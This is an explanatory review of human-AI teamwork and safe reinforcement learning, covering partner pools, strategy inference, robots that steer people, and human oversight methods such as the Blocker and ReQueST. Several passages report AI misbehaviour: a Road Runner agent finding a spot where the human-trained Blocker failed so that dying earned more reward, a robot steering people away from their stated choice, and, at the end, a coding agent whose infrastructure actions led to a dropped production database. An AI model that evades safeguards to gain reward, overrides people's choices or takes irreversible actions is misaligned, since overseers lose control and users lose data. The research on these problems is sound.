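Chirra and colleagues tested several two-player agents by pairing them with these surrogates and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which members of the Hanabi community wrote to follow a basic set of human conventions.

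| Agent | With agents from other runs | With human surrogates | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play, rewarded for varied actions | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, given the conventions in writing | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Self-play guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

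The second row shows that a high cross-play score doesn't guarantee good play with other partners. Rewarding varied actions makes separate training runs converge on the same way of playing, so their agents work together almost perfectly. But humans don't play that way, and these agents do worse with the surrogates than agents trained by ordinary self-play. Off-belief learning, which makes an agent interpret earlier moves as if a simple reference player had made them, avoids some of the private codes but can't teach the agent the bot's conventions.

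A written description of the conventions raised the Claude program's score with the bot from 14.9 to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot gets with itself. The description did not help with the surrogates, whose human models mix basic and advanced conventions. The agent in the last row combines written conventions with long practice. It trains by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the actions of a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote from the description.

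### What to vary, and when to record people

Adding partners helps only while the new ones behave differently from those already in the pool. Strouse and colleagues found that going from 4 to 32 self-play partners, each with its early versions, raised deliveries with a surrogate from 8.4 to 10.6, but 128 partners reached only 10.8. When Yu and colleagues kept duplicate partners, their pool grew from 36 to 54 and their agent got worse in two of the three kitchens they checked. Partners also have to remain able to do the task most of the time. In Counter Circuit, Kang and colleagues' cross-play score fell from 168 to 119 when they blocked states without considering how essential they were, and to 69 when the agent practised only with partners that avoided certain states and never with copies of itself.

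Training partners should differ from each other in the same ways the agent's future partners will. Weak partners are useful in training for nearly any job, and early versions of trained agents can serve as weak partners without extra training. Partners with different aims are useful when there is more than one reasonable way to do the job, as with onions and tomatoes. If the workplace will change, varying the partners in one room helps very little, and the designer needs to train the agent in many rooms.

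None of this shows whether the pool is missing something that people do. A designer could check with little effort by recording a few people at the task, counting the events in their games as Yu and colleagues do, and looking for counts that no partner in the pool comes near. In Distant Tomato, recording a single person carrying tomatoes would have exposed the gap. If the missing behaviour is easy to name, the designer can add an event for it without making more recordings.

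Recordings of people are the better choice when the behaviour is hard to name or when people follow conventions that the task doesn't imply. In Hanabi, an agent can't learn what a community means by a hint, however much it practises with other programs. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* describes two Hanabi agents built from human games that did better than human experts when paired with a wide range of strangers. The experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours, still did clearly better when they played with one another, though the number of games in each group was small. Where people have already written their conventions down, using that document may take less effort than collecting games.

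The cost of human data also depends on the task. The usual argument that it is too expensive is weak in Overcooked, where Strouse and colleagues paid their participants about $20 an hour, while their pool of simulated partners took days to train. The argument is stronger for surgery or disaster response, where skilled people are scarce and their mistakes can't be collected on demand. In those fields, a simulated pool can supply most of the practice, and the few existing recordings of people are probably most useful for choosing which simulated partners the agent meets most often, as Liang and colleagues did.

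## Adjusting to the person during the work

Training with a varied pool of partners prepares an agent for many people, but in each game it plays with only one. In Coordination Ring, it has to work out which way this person goes around and notice if they change direction. During the task, an agent can revise its estimate of the partner's strategy, take on different jobs, intervene more or less often, and change its speed. The person is also adjusting, which can cancel out the agent's adjustments.

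### Recognising the partner's strategy

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes TALENTS, an agent that sorts partners into groups and learns a response to each. Its designers prepare it in three steps:

1. They record 500 to 700 games between simulated players and train a variational autoencoder on them, as in GAMMA. Here the encoder reduces 50 steps of play to eight numbers, and the decoder predicts the player's next 50 actions.
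2. A clustering program puts similar styles into groups. It chooses the number of groups that separates them most cleanly, which was eleven in one kitchen.
3. They train one agent to respond to all the groups. For each practice game, the decoder plays a partner from one group and the agent is told which. For each group, the agent learns how much to favour or avoid each of its own actions.

The number of groups affects the agent's score. In the kitchen with eleven groups, the agent scored 866, but it scored 651 with a single group and 649 with sixteen.

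In a real game nobody tells the agent which group its partner belongs to, so it gives each of the $K$ groups a weight $w_k$, equal at first. When the partner acts, the agent looks up the probability $p_k$ that each group's decoder had given that action. It then updates the weights in two stages:

$$\tilde w_k = \frac{w_k\,p_k^{\,\eta}}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j^{\,\eta}}, \qquad w_k^{\text{new}} = (1-\sigma)\,\tilde w_k + \frac{\sigma}{K}.$$

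The first stage raises the weight of groups that predicted the action well. This update is Bayes' rule when $\eta$ is 1, and a smaller $\eta$ makes it slower. The second stage takes a share $\sigma$ of the total weight and divides it equally among all the groups. The agent then plays its response to the group with the largest weight.

The second stage keeps the agent from becoming too certain to revise its estimate. The designers set $\sigma$ to 0.4, so with eleven groups every weight stays between about 4% and about 64%, and a group with a low weight can regain the highest weight after a few actions. These weights are useful for picking a response, but they are poor measures of confidence. If the agent in the ask-or-act example used them as probabilities, it would always ask, because it needed to be 97.5% sure before acting.

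To test this, the designers swapped the partner for one with a different strategy at step 1,200 of a 2,400-step game. The full version adjusted to the new partner. A version without the second stage failed to update, like an agent that assumes a person's aim never changes, and earned less in the second half.

In the human study, 119 people each played three four-minute rounds in one kitchen, in random order: one with TALENTS, one with a GAMMA agent and one with an ordinary agent trained against the same pool. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. People also found TALENTS more trustworthy and smoother to work with than the ordinary agent. But nobody played with the version of TALENTS without the second stage, so the study doesn't separate the benefit of tracking changes from the benefit of better training.

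TALENTS did worse than the ordinary agent with simulated partners in Forced Coordination, whichever pool it trained with. Its designers think it practised too often with partners who contributed nothing. In that kitchen, an agent can't make soup without its partner's help, so it gets no reward to learn from. They also acknowledge that TALENTS can adapt only to people who resemble the players in its training data.

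### Choosing among specialists

TALENTS is a single policy with adjustments for each group. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) instead train a separate specialist for each group, because one agent trained against a whole pool often settles on a compromise that works only tolerably with everybody.

They show this with a guessing game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it with one of four letters. Bob gains a point for a correct guess, loses one for a wrong guess, and can pass. Each Alice has her own code, which Bob could learn because he sees the true number after each of the 16 rounds. As the number of Alices in training grew, a single Bob adapted poorly, while a program that chose among specialised Bobs kept its advantage.

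Ni and colleagues group partners by how well they play together. If $J(A,B)$ is the score when a player from pair $A$ joins one from pair $B$, averaged over who takes which position, the similarity of the two pairs is

$$s(A,B) = \frac{2\,J(A,B)}{J(A,A) + J(B,B)}.$$

By this measure, the self-play agents that Gessler and colleagues tested would have an average similarity of about 0.99 in Cramped Room and 0.45 in Coordination Ring. Two cooks who move differently but need the same help can therefore be in the same group.

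To choose a specialist, the agent predicts which of 44 things its partner intends to do next, such as taking an onion from the pile. One network learns to make these predictions for all kinds of partners, and each of the other networks learns from a single group. During the game, the agent picks the specialist for the group whose network makes predictions closest to the general network's. It starts with a random specialist because it has no history yet.

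With ten unfamiliar partners in each of seven kitchens, this method matched or beat a single agent in six kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when their view was restricted. Shortening the list to six intentions changed the average score little, though a list that is too coarse can merge strategies that need different responses. All the partners were programs trained in much the same way as the pool, so there is better evidence that TALENTS works with people.

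### Judging whether the person will follow advice

An agent that recognises a person's strategy must still decide whether to interfere with it. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, study this choice in a game where a person steers a robot across a frozen lake. Both misjudge some of the slippery squares, and fog hides part of the lake from the person, so either may know better. After the person picks a move, the robot can carry it out, refuse it or make a different move, with or without an explanation. The person can then accept the robot's choice or insist on their own.

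In a first study with 30 people, the robot always used the same rule to decide when to intervene, and only how it intervened varied. Every type of intervention worked better than no help. Teams scored highest when the robot took control, but the robot most people liked least was the one that took control without explanation. They preferred the one that refused a move and explained why, although explanations didn't raise scores.

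Natarajan and colleagues then built a robot that estimates how likely the person is to comply by counting acceptances and refusals, using a beta distribution. If it starts with one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary refusal, then sees three acceptances and one refusal, its estimate is $(1+3)/(2+4)$, or 67%. The robot simulates many continuations in which the person complies at the estimated rate and otherwise mostly makes sensible moves, then chooses the response with the best expected score. It can therefore hold back when the person would probably insist anyway.

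In a second study, 25 people scored higher with this robot than with the fixed rule, and 68% ranked it first. In simulations, the same planner did worse without its model of the person, especially with unskilled players. No one in the study played with that version, so some of the improvement may have come from better planning rather than from the model. Each person also played only two rounds with each robot.

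An agent that counts only how often people immediately accept its advice can miss much of the advice's effect. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people choose among six slot machines 30 times. Each time, the person named a machine, saw the agent's suggestion and then made a final choice. People switched to the suggested machine only about once in 30 turns, but the suggestions changed which machines they chose later.

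A designer who chooses an adviser by how well it plays alone may pick the wrong one. Pandya and colleagues measured the reward each player lost compared with always using the best machine. Playing alone, two of the agents lost 22 and 23 points, about the same as people did. Yet teams advised by the first lost about six points fewer than teams advised by the second. A third agent lost 36 points alone but was about as good an adviser as the second.

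### Steering a willing person to another plan

Some robots try to change the person's plan. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) gives the example of a person and a robot carrying a table, which they can turn clockwise or anticlockwise. When they disagree, the person may switch to the robot's direction at the next step. The probability of switching, $\alpha$, is the person's *adaptability*, which ranges from 0 for someone who never switches to 1 for someone who switches immediately.

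*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) applies this model to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick towards one of two bottles. The robot estimates which bottle the person wants and how adaptable they are. It receives 11 points for reaching the bottle it considers better and 10 for reaching the other. It loses 0.32 points for each step in which it seems to be heading for a different bottle from the person.

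These numbers determine roughly when the robot should insist. A person who switches with probability $\alpha$ at each step takes $1/\alpha$ steps on average to switch, so the disagreement loses about $0.32/\alpha$ points. Insisting gains 1 point, which exceeds the expected loss when $\alpha$ is above about 0.32. The expected loss is 0.43 when $\alpha$ is 0.75 and 1.28 when $\alpha$ is 0.25. The robot learns $\alpha$ by starting towards its own bottle. If the person keeps pushing the other way, the robot's estimate of $\alpha$ falls and it gives in.

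Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this with 51 people, who first said which bottle they wanted. The experimenters then made the other bottle the better one. Of the 16 people with the adaptive robot, 12 switched to its bottle in at least one of three trials, and 9 did so in the last. Only 2 of the 17 people with an obedient robot switched. People trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than one that always stuck to its own choice. Trust in the adaptive and obedient robots did not differ significantly, but a difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports the same pattern in experiments where people and robots carried objects together or moved around each other.

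One objection is that the person may have had a good reason for their choice. The robot's bottle was better only because the experimenters had decided so, and the model treats the person's stated preference as a mistake and deducts one point for it. The experimenters told participants that the robot had a mind of its own, but not why its bottle was better. Adaptability measures only whether people give way, so someone who is tired of fighting a joystick scores the same as someone who has been persuaded. In simulations, even a person with $\alpha$ at 0 sometimes ended up at the robot's bottle, because the robot was nearly there before it inferred that they wouldn't switch.

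Steering is easier to defend when the person shares the robot's objective but lacks a fact, for example that a grasp is unstable and the object will fall. Even then, the robot could tell the person and let them decide. If it can't do that, it should at least allow for a hidden objective. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that such an objective makes the person's bottle worth 16 points instead of 10. Their choice is then worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 16 = 11.2$ points on average, and the robot should follow it.

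A machine can also steer people without any model of what they want. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) asked people to move a mouse to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height also depended on the hidden actions of a machine with a different aim. In one experiment with 20 people, the machine set its action to a multiple of the person's. It tried slightly different multiples in pairs of trials and moved towards whichever gave it a better result. People ended up close to the machine's ideal outcome, with worse results for themselves, although they were responding as well as they could to what they saw. Chasnov and colleagues conclude that such algorithms may need limits when their goals differ from people's. The person's actions alone would look like willing cooperation, so a designer has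 to check whether the person's own results got worse.

### Working at the person's pace

An agent can correctly identify what its partner is doing and still act too fast for them. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) tested this in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* by running one Overcooked policy, trained by self-play, at two speeds. In the first study, with 91 people, it acted on every frame. In the second, with 85 other people, it waited as long between actions as human players do.

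They divided each human-AI team's score by that of the better homogeneous team, which was either two people or two copies of the program. This ratio was 0.13 at machine speed and 0.75 at human speed. Slowing the program also lowered the benchmark, because the score of two copies playing together fell from far above that of two people to about the same level. The increase in the ratio therefore doesn't mean that the mixed team became almost six times as productive. Even at human speed, it did significantly worse than two people or two copies of the program.

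The division of labour changed too. At machine speed, people did more of every job the researchers counted than the program did. At human speed, the program put relatively more of the onions in pots, and people did more of the plating.

The main limitation is that the program had trained only with partners as fast as itself. A slow person was therefore unfamiliar to it, like the plates on the counters that confused earlier agents, and the low score at machine speed may reflect this unfamiliarity more than speed itself. Roessling and colleagues suggest training with partners of many speeds to test this. Slowing an agent may also weaken its long-term planning. The designers of TALENTS suspect this happened when they slowed their agent because people took only three or four actions a second in a game built for ten.

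### When both sides learn

Two people who meet in a corridor sometimes step aside in the same direction, then both step back. Learning partners can do the same, because each one adjusts to what the other was doing a moment ago. Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which this gets worse with every round. Three agents each take a noisy reading of the same quantity and multiply it by a number $K$, and the team reports the average. Each agent's best $K$, given the other two, is

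$$K_i = 2 - \tfrac{2}{3}\,(K_j + K_k).$$

The team does best when all three use about 0.86. If they start at 0 and all move fully to their best reply at the same time, they overshoot further each time, but they settle almost immediately if they move only halfway.

| Round | $K$ when all jump | $K$ when all move halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.67 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2.89 | 0.86 |
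| 4 | −1.85 | 0.86 |

Taking turns to learn also works, because when only one agent learns at a time, each change can only raise the team's score or leave it unchanged, so the score must settle. But the partners may settle into habits that neither can improve alone, such as two cooks who both go the long way round. Turn-taking is also slow. In most of 12 simulated tasks, Nekoei and colleagues got better results by letting one agent learn fast while the others learned slowly, and rotating which agent learned fast.

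An agent can't stop a person from changing, so it can control only how fast it changes itself. Research on devices that turn brain activity into movement offers some guidance, because both the user and the device adapt. The review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports that completely retraining the device every day disrupts the user's learning, while occasional adjustments let skill build up much as it does with a fixed device.

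Slower adaptation isn't always better. In the simulations of *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, the user and interface settled fastest when both adapted at the same speed. In another of Chasnov and colleagues' experiments, people did better as the machine adjusted faster. A machine that reacts almost instantly in effect follows a fixed rule, which the person can learn to use.

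Assigning roles is another way to stop the chase. In *Learning from My Partner's Actions*, Losey, Li and colleagues (2019) consider two robots carrying a table, each of which sees obstacles that the other can't. If one pulls left, it may have seen an obstacle, or it may be reacting to its partner's last pull. Losey and colleagues therefore make one robot a *speaker*, which acts only on what it sees, and the other a *listener*, which can then safely infer an obstacle from an unexpected pull. The roles have to alternate because a robot that only speaks never learns what its partner sees. Losey and colleagues also prove that in some systems a team with permanent roles becomes unstable however its designers tune it.

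Agents can also learn such roles. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) use a kitchen where two cooks must settle on one of three recipes without talking. They first train agents with simple partners that each stick to one recipe, so the agents learn to wait and see what their partner is making. The researchers then freeze these agents and train a new agent with them. Because its partners wait, the new agent learns to lead, and it commits to a recipe first in 80% of games. Since only one side learns at each stage, the two can't keep adjusting to each other's changes or develop signals only they understand. Agents that learned simultaneously succeeded in every game with the partners they trained with, but in only 19% of games with others.

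Twenty-five people then played with the new agent and with PACE, an earlier adaptive agent. They delivered a dish in 80% of games with the new agent and 52% with PACE. Their success rose over five consecutive games with the new agent but stayed flat with PACE. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found almost no works that measured whether adaptation improved team synergy over time, and only seven in which both sides truly adapted.

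An agent that leads also chooses the recipe. This is harmless when all three recipes are worth the same, but the objection to steering applies again if the person prefers one of them. The agent may also lead towards a recipe its partner can't make. When Biswas and colleagues gave the simulated partners different abilities, the agent learned to pick up a single ingredient and watch the partner's reaction before committing to a recipe. If the partner couldn't use that ingredient, the agent switched in 61% of games. The pair succeeded in 21% of the games where it switched and in none where it didn't.

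## Limiting what the agent may try while it learns

An agent that adapts to a person by trying unfamiliar actions needs safe exploration, which means keeping the risk of serious harm within a set limit while it learns. The designer must choose that limit and find a way to enforce it before the agent has learned which actions are dangerous.

### A limit on expected cost

Researchers usually write the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, in which each step brings a cost as well as a reward. The cost measures harm. In the version that Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use, the goal is

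$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, $J_c(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, and $d$ is the budget. For a tank, the cost could be 1 for each neutral tank it destroys. If $d$ is 0.1, the tank is allowed to destroy at most one neutral tank in ten battles on average.

Rivera and colleagues' score lets a tank make up for destroying neutral tanks by destroying more enemies. If the number of neutral tanks it may destroy were limited instead, destroying more enemies would not make up for exceeding the limit.

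The most common way to solve the problem turns the limit back into a penalty and lets training find the right size for it. The designer introduces a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which acts as a price per unit of cost:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

Training then repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy at the current price, by raising $J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)$.
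2. Run the policy for a while and measure its average cost, $\hat J_c$.
3. Update the price to $\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat J_c - d)\bigr)$, where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises if the policy went over budget and falls if it stayed under.

Suppose a hospital robot moving at $v$ metres per second makes $20v - 5v^2$ deliveries an hour and has $v$ near-collisions an hour, and the limit is one near-collision an hour. At price $\lambda$, its best speed is $(20 - \lambda)/10$. With $\eta$ at 5, training goes like this:

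| Round | Price $\lambda$ | Speed | Deliveries per hour | Near-collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.50 | 18.8 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 1.25 | 17.2 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 1.13 | 16.2 | 1.13 |
| Eventually | 10 | 1.00 | 15.0 | 1.00 |

The method finds the right speed, but every policy it tries before then breaks the limit. If the penalty started at 20, the robot would approach the right speed from the safe side, standing still in the first round and moving at half a metre per second in the second. However, a robot that stands still learns nothing about the corridor, and Staley and colleagues' tanks did worse when they faced the full penalty from the start. Designers therefore have a reason to keep the penalty low early in training, when the agent knows least about what is dangerous.

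### Why a safe average still allows accidents

*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that methods of this kind guarantee safety only after training has converged, and then only in probability. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) distinguishes safe exploration from safe reinforcement learning in general by the requirement that every policy the agent uses during training be safe, as well as the final one.

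Even that may not be enough when the harm is rare and serious. Suppose every policy in training has a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring someone in each episode, and the designer considers this acceptable. Over 2,000 episodes, the chance of at least one injury is

$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 0.86,$$

and the expected number of injuries is two. To bring the chance of any injury down to 5%, the risk per episode would have to be about 1 in 39,000. Testing can't easily confirm a risk that low, because it would take about 117,000 episodes without an injury to be 95% confident of it.

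The designer should set the budget based on the number of episodes planned, not on what seems tolerable in one episode. For injuries, a limit at every moment makes more sense than a limit on the average. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* requires $h(x_t) \le 0$ at every step, where $h$ is a function of the state, such as a minimum distance minus the actual distance to the nearest person. Wendl and colleagues guarantee that each policy stays within its average budget, and leave limits on particular states to future work.

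### What a human teammate changes

With a person in the loop, an action has no fixed level of danger. If $b$ is the person's response to the agent's action $a$ in situation $s$, then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_H(b \mid s, a)\; P(\text{harm} \mid s, a, b).$$

Suppose a factory robot tries handing over parts faster. The chance of injury is 0.01% if the worker waits for the arm to stop, but 10% if the worker reaches in early. With someone who reaches in early 1% of the time, the overall risk is about 0.11% per handover, and at 5% it is about 0.51%. A long run of safe handovers can make the next one more dangerous, because a worker who has come to trust the robot may well reach in early more often.

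In *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) found that most work on safe robot learning ignores how people and robots influence each other. They also point out that researchers often assume people give correct safety signals, although people may misjudge a danger or report it wrongly.

People also rescue agents from their mistakes, which can hide the danger. If a worker snatches a hand away from a fast-moving robot in time, the robot's log records a harmless handover, and the robot learns that the fast movement is safe. It may then injure someone with slower reactions. The designer can avoid this by penalizing the agent for each rescue. RLIF, an earlier method described in *UniIntervene++* (2026), gives the agent a negative reward whenever a person starts to take over. However, a nervous supervisor who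 takes over too early will teach the agent to avoid harmless actions.

Experiments also use up people's patience and trust. A cook may stop relying on an agent that keeps putting onions in odd places to see what happens, and the agent then can't learn how that cook behaves with a partner they trust. A constrained problem can limit several things at once, so a designer could set a separate limit on odd but harmless actions, say three an hour.

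### Making the mistakes with simulated people

An agent that practises with surrogates for human teammates can make millions of mistakes without hurting anyone. But surrogates are least reliable in dangerous situations. People avoid accidents, so recordings of their behaviour contain few of them, and a surrogate built from those recordings is trained on almost no examples of how a worker reacts when a robot arm swings towards them.

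An agent trained safely with simulated surrogates who step back could learn a movement that is dangerous around people who freeze. One precaution is to make some surrogates freeze, some step back and some step forward, and to treat an action as unproven if its safety depends on how the person reacts. Simulation is still useful for removing the worst behaviour, and the policy it produces can be a starting point for more limited learning with real people.

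### A person who blocks bad actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch every action the agent proposed. If an action would have been catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A program called the *Blocker* learned to imitate the person's decisions. Once it did well on examples it hadn't trained on, it took over from the person permanently.

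The tests used three Atari games, each with an outcome defined as catastrophic. The *Pong* agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, the *Space Invaders* agent had to avoid shooting its own barriers, and the *Road Runner* agent had to avoid losing a life on the first level. After up to 4.5 hours of human oversight, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe in the first two games, and the agents still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, the death rate was 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without oversight.

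For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. Long after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The catastrophic actions stopped only when they switched off learning and made the agent always choose its top-rated action. An agent that keeps learning on the job therefore needs a safeguard even after a long safe record.

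The main problem with the scheme is labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate the oversight time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours.

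The Blocker takes much longer to train when the agent is careful, because a careful agent produces few examples of what to block. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. This is a problem for a designer who wants to train the agent in simulation first and then add a human blocker, because by then the agent would have stopped making most of the mistakes that the Blocker learns from. Saunders and colleagues suggest training a separate agent to seek out catastrophes, which it could do in simulation.

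Saunders and colleagues' first Blocker for Road Runner failed. Agents in this game tend to learn to die at the right moment so that they can repeat the first level, where scoring is easier than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and the death rate was low for most of the training. After 16 million frames, the agent found that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had apparently not learned to recognise danger in that position, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, and the retrained version cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

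A designer can look for this kind of failure by plotting accidents and reward together. Earlier in the same run, the death rate briefly rose a few times while the reward fell, as expected from ordinary mistakes. When both rise, the agent has probably found a way to get more reward by bypassing the safeguard.

Blocking also works only if the person can react in time and changing the last action before the accident can still prevent it. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that met this condition and slowed the games down during oversight. A teammate with their own work to do can't check an action every 0.8 seconds, so the job probably needs a separate supervisor. Nine years later, according to *UniIntervene++*, human-in-the-loop robot learning still generally relies on the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. The paper proposes giving these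 jobs to a second agent that learns alongside the robot, with human takeover as a fallback.

### Asking people about imagined behaviour

ReQueST, introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), lets people point out dangers before the agent meets them. The method trains a model to predict the result of each action, then uses it to generate imagined behaviour. A person labels each imagined step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model learns to predict the labels. The agent starts work only when the person is satisfied with the reward model.

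To use the person's time well, ReQueST searches for four kinds of imagined behaviour:

- behaviour on which several versions of the reward model disagree
- behaviour that the reward model rates very highly, in case it is wrong and the agent would exploit the error
- behaviour that it rates very badly, so that the person can confirm what counts as unsafe
- behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled so far.

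*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes a test of ReQueST with simulated users. The agent trained in one corner of a map, then started from the opposite corner, near a trap. Its reward model recognised every unsafe position, although the agent had never visited one, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents that had learned only from what happened in the training corner had no data about the trap and failed about 75% of the time. The ReQueST agent didn't always finish the task, and its success rate varied between about 60% and 80%.

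In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people and a more realistic world, an arena where the agent collects apples and can fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the prediction model. Labelling took another 10 hours. People watched short imagined clips and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment, instead of choosing from three labels.

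The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, and all of them happened when contractors made mistakes while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed those falls from the data and repeated the procedure, the agent was about as safe as before, so the method doesn't need recordings of accidents.

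The method needs people who can explore safely, which rules out tasks that only a few experts can do, such as helicopter aerobatics. Rahtz and colleagues also assume that people can recognise danger when they see it, and that the task has situations that are nearly unsafe. When a robot holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor, there is no nearly unsafe stage to warn people, because the cup is safe until the robot lets go. The contractors' work was monotonous, and some reported mild motion sickness.

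Neither experiment had a human teammate in the scene, and adding one would be difficult because the prediction model would have to predict how that person reacts. If a simulated handover wrongly shows the worker waiting for the arm to stop, the person labelling the clip will see a safe handover and approve it. ReQueST avoids accidents during training, but it still depends on an accurate model of how people behave.

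### Exploring outward from safe behaviour

Another approach starts from behaviour that the designer already knows to be safe and extends it gradually. The method of Wendl and colleagues, SOOPER, needs a cautious fallback policy, which can come from a simulator or from earlier recordings. Before each action, the agent adds up the cost so far, the predicted cost of taking the action and then switching to the fallback, and an extra charge for how uncertain the prediction is. It takes the action only if the total is below the budget:

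$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d.$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far, and $Q_c$ is the pessimistic prediction, including the charge for uncertainty. Suppose the budget is 1, the agent has used 0.3 of it, and the model predicts a further 0.5. With an uncertainty charge of 0.3, the total is 1.1 and the fallback takes over. After more experience in similar situations, the charge may drop to 0.1, and the total of 0.9 allows the same action. (The example leaves out discounting.)

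Between real episodes, the agent practises in its learned model of the world. An imagined episode ends wherever the fallback would have taken over, and the agent then receives only the reward the fallback is expected to earn. It therefore learns to avoid situations that trigger the fallback if it can do better by itself. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations it is unsure about. These visits reduce its uncertainty, which lets it try more.

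Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres, with 60 control decisions a second. In five repetitions, the final policy earned about twice the reward of the starting policy, and the car stayed within its safety budget throughout.

*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no fallback policy. The designer specifies a safe region and a function that measures how far inside it the system is. When the agent is too uncertain to find an action certain to keep it inside, it tries the action that might take it furthest from the edge, measures what happens and updates its model. Capone and colleagues prove that with high probability the agent learns enough before it reaches the edge, if it measures often enough and a suitable action always exists. They tested the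 method in simulations of cruise control and a quadcopter.

In 2025 and 2026, Lagrangian methods were still the most common in safe reinforcement learning. They scale easily but give no safety guarantee during training. Wendl and colleagues write that methods with guarantees often struggle with complex tasks, and *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds that step-by-step guarantees can require extra computation and make exploration too cautious. SOOPER narrows the gap between the two kinds of method, since it has a safety guarantee for every episode and also learned a simulated task from camera-like images.

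Its guarantee is hard to extend to a team. The proof assumes that the world follows fixed rules, apart from random noise that is independent from step to step. That assumption is reasonable for a race car but not for a worker who repeats the same mistake or reaches in earlier as they come to trust the robot. Until someone tests these methods with people, a designer could use the policy from simulation as the fallback, have a supervisor block actions in the first sessions, and keep the robot slow and weak enough to do little damage if the supervisor fails to block an unsafe action.

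### Software agents and the undo button

A coding agent that runs a command to see whether it works is also exploring, often in a system that other people depend on. Its designers rarely have a cost function or a model of the system, but they can restrict the actions that nobody could undo and let the agent take the rest freely. The calculation that gave an 86% chance of harm then matters mainly for the irreversible actions, because other mistakes take only time to fix.

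*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post by the engineer Alexey Grigorev on his blog alexeyondata, describes how an agent crossed that line on 26 February 2026. Fortune (2026) also reported the case. Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a state file. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of his existing systems and began to create duplicates.

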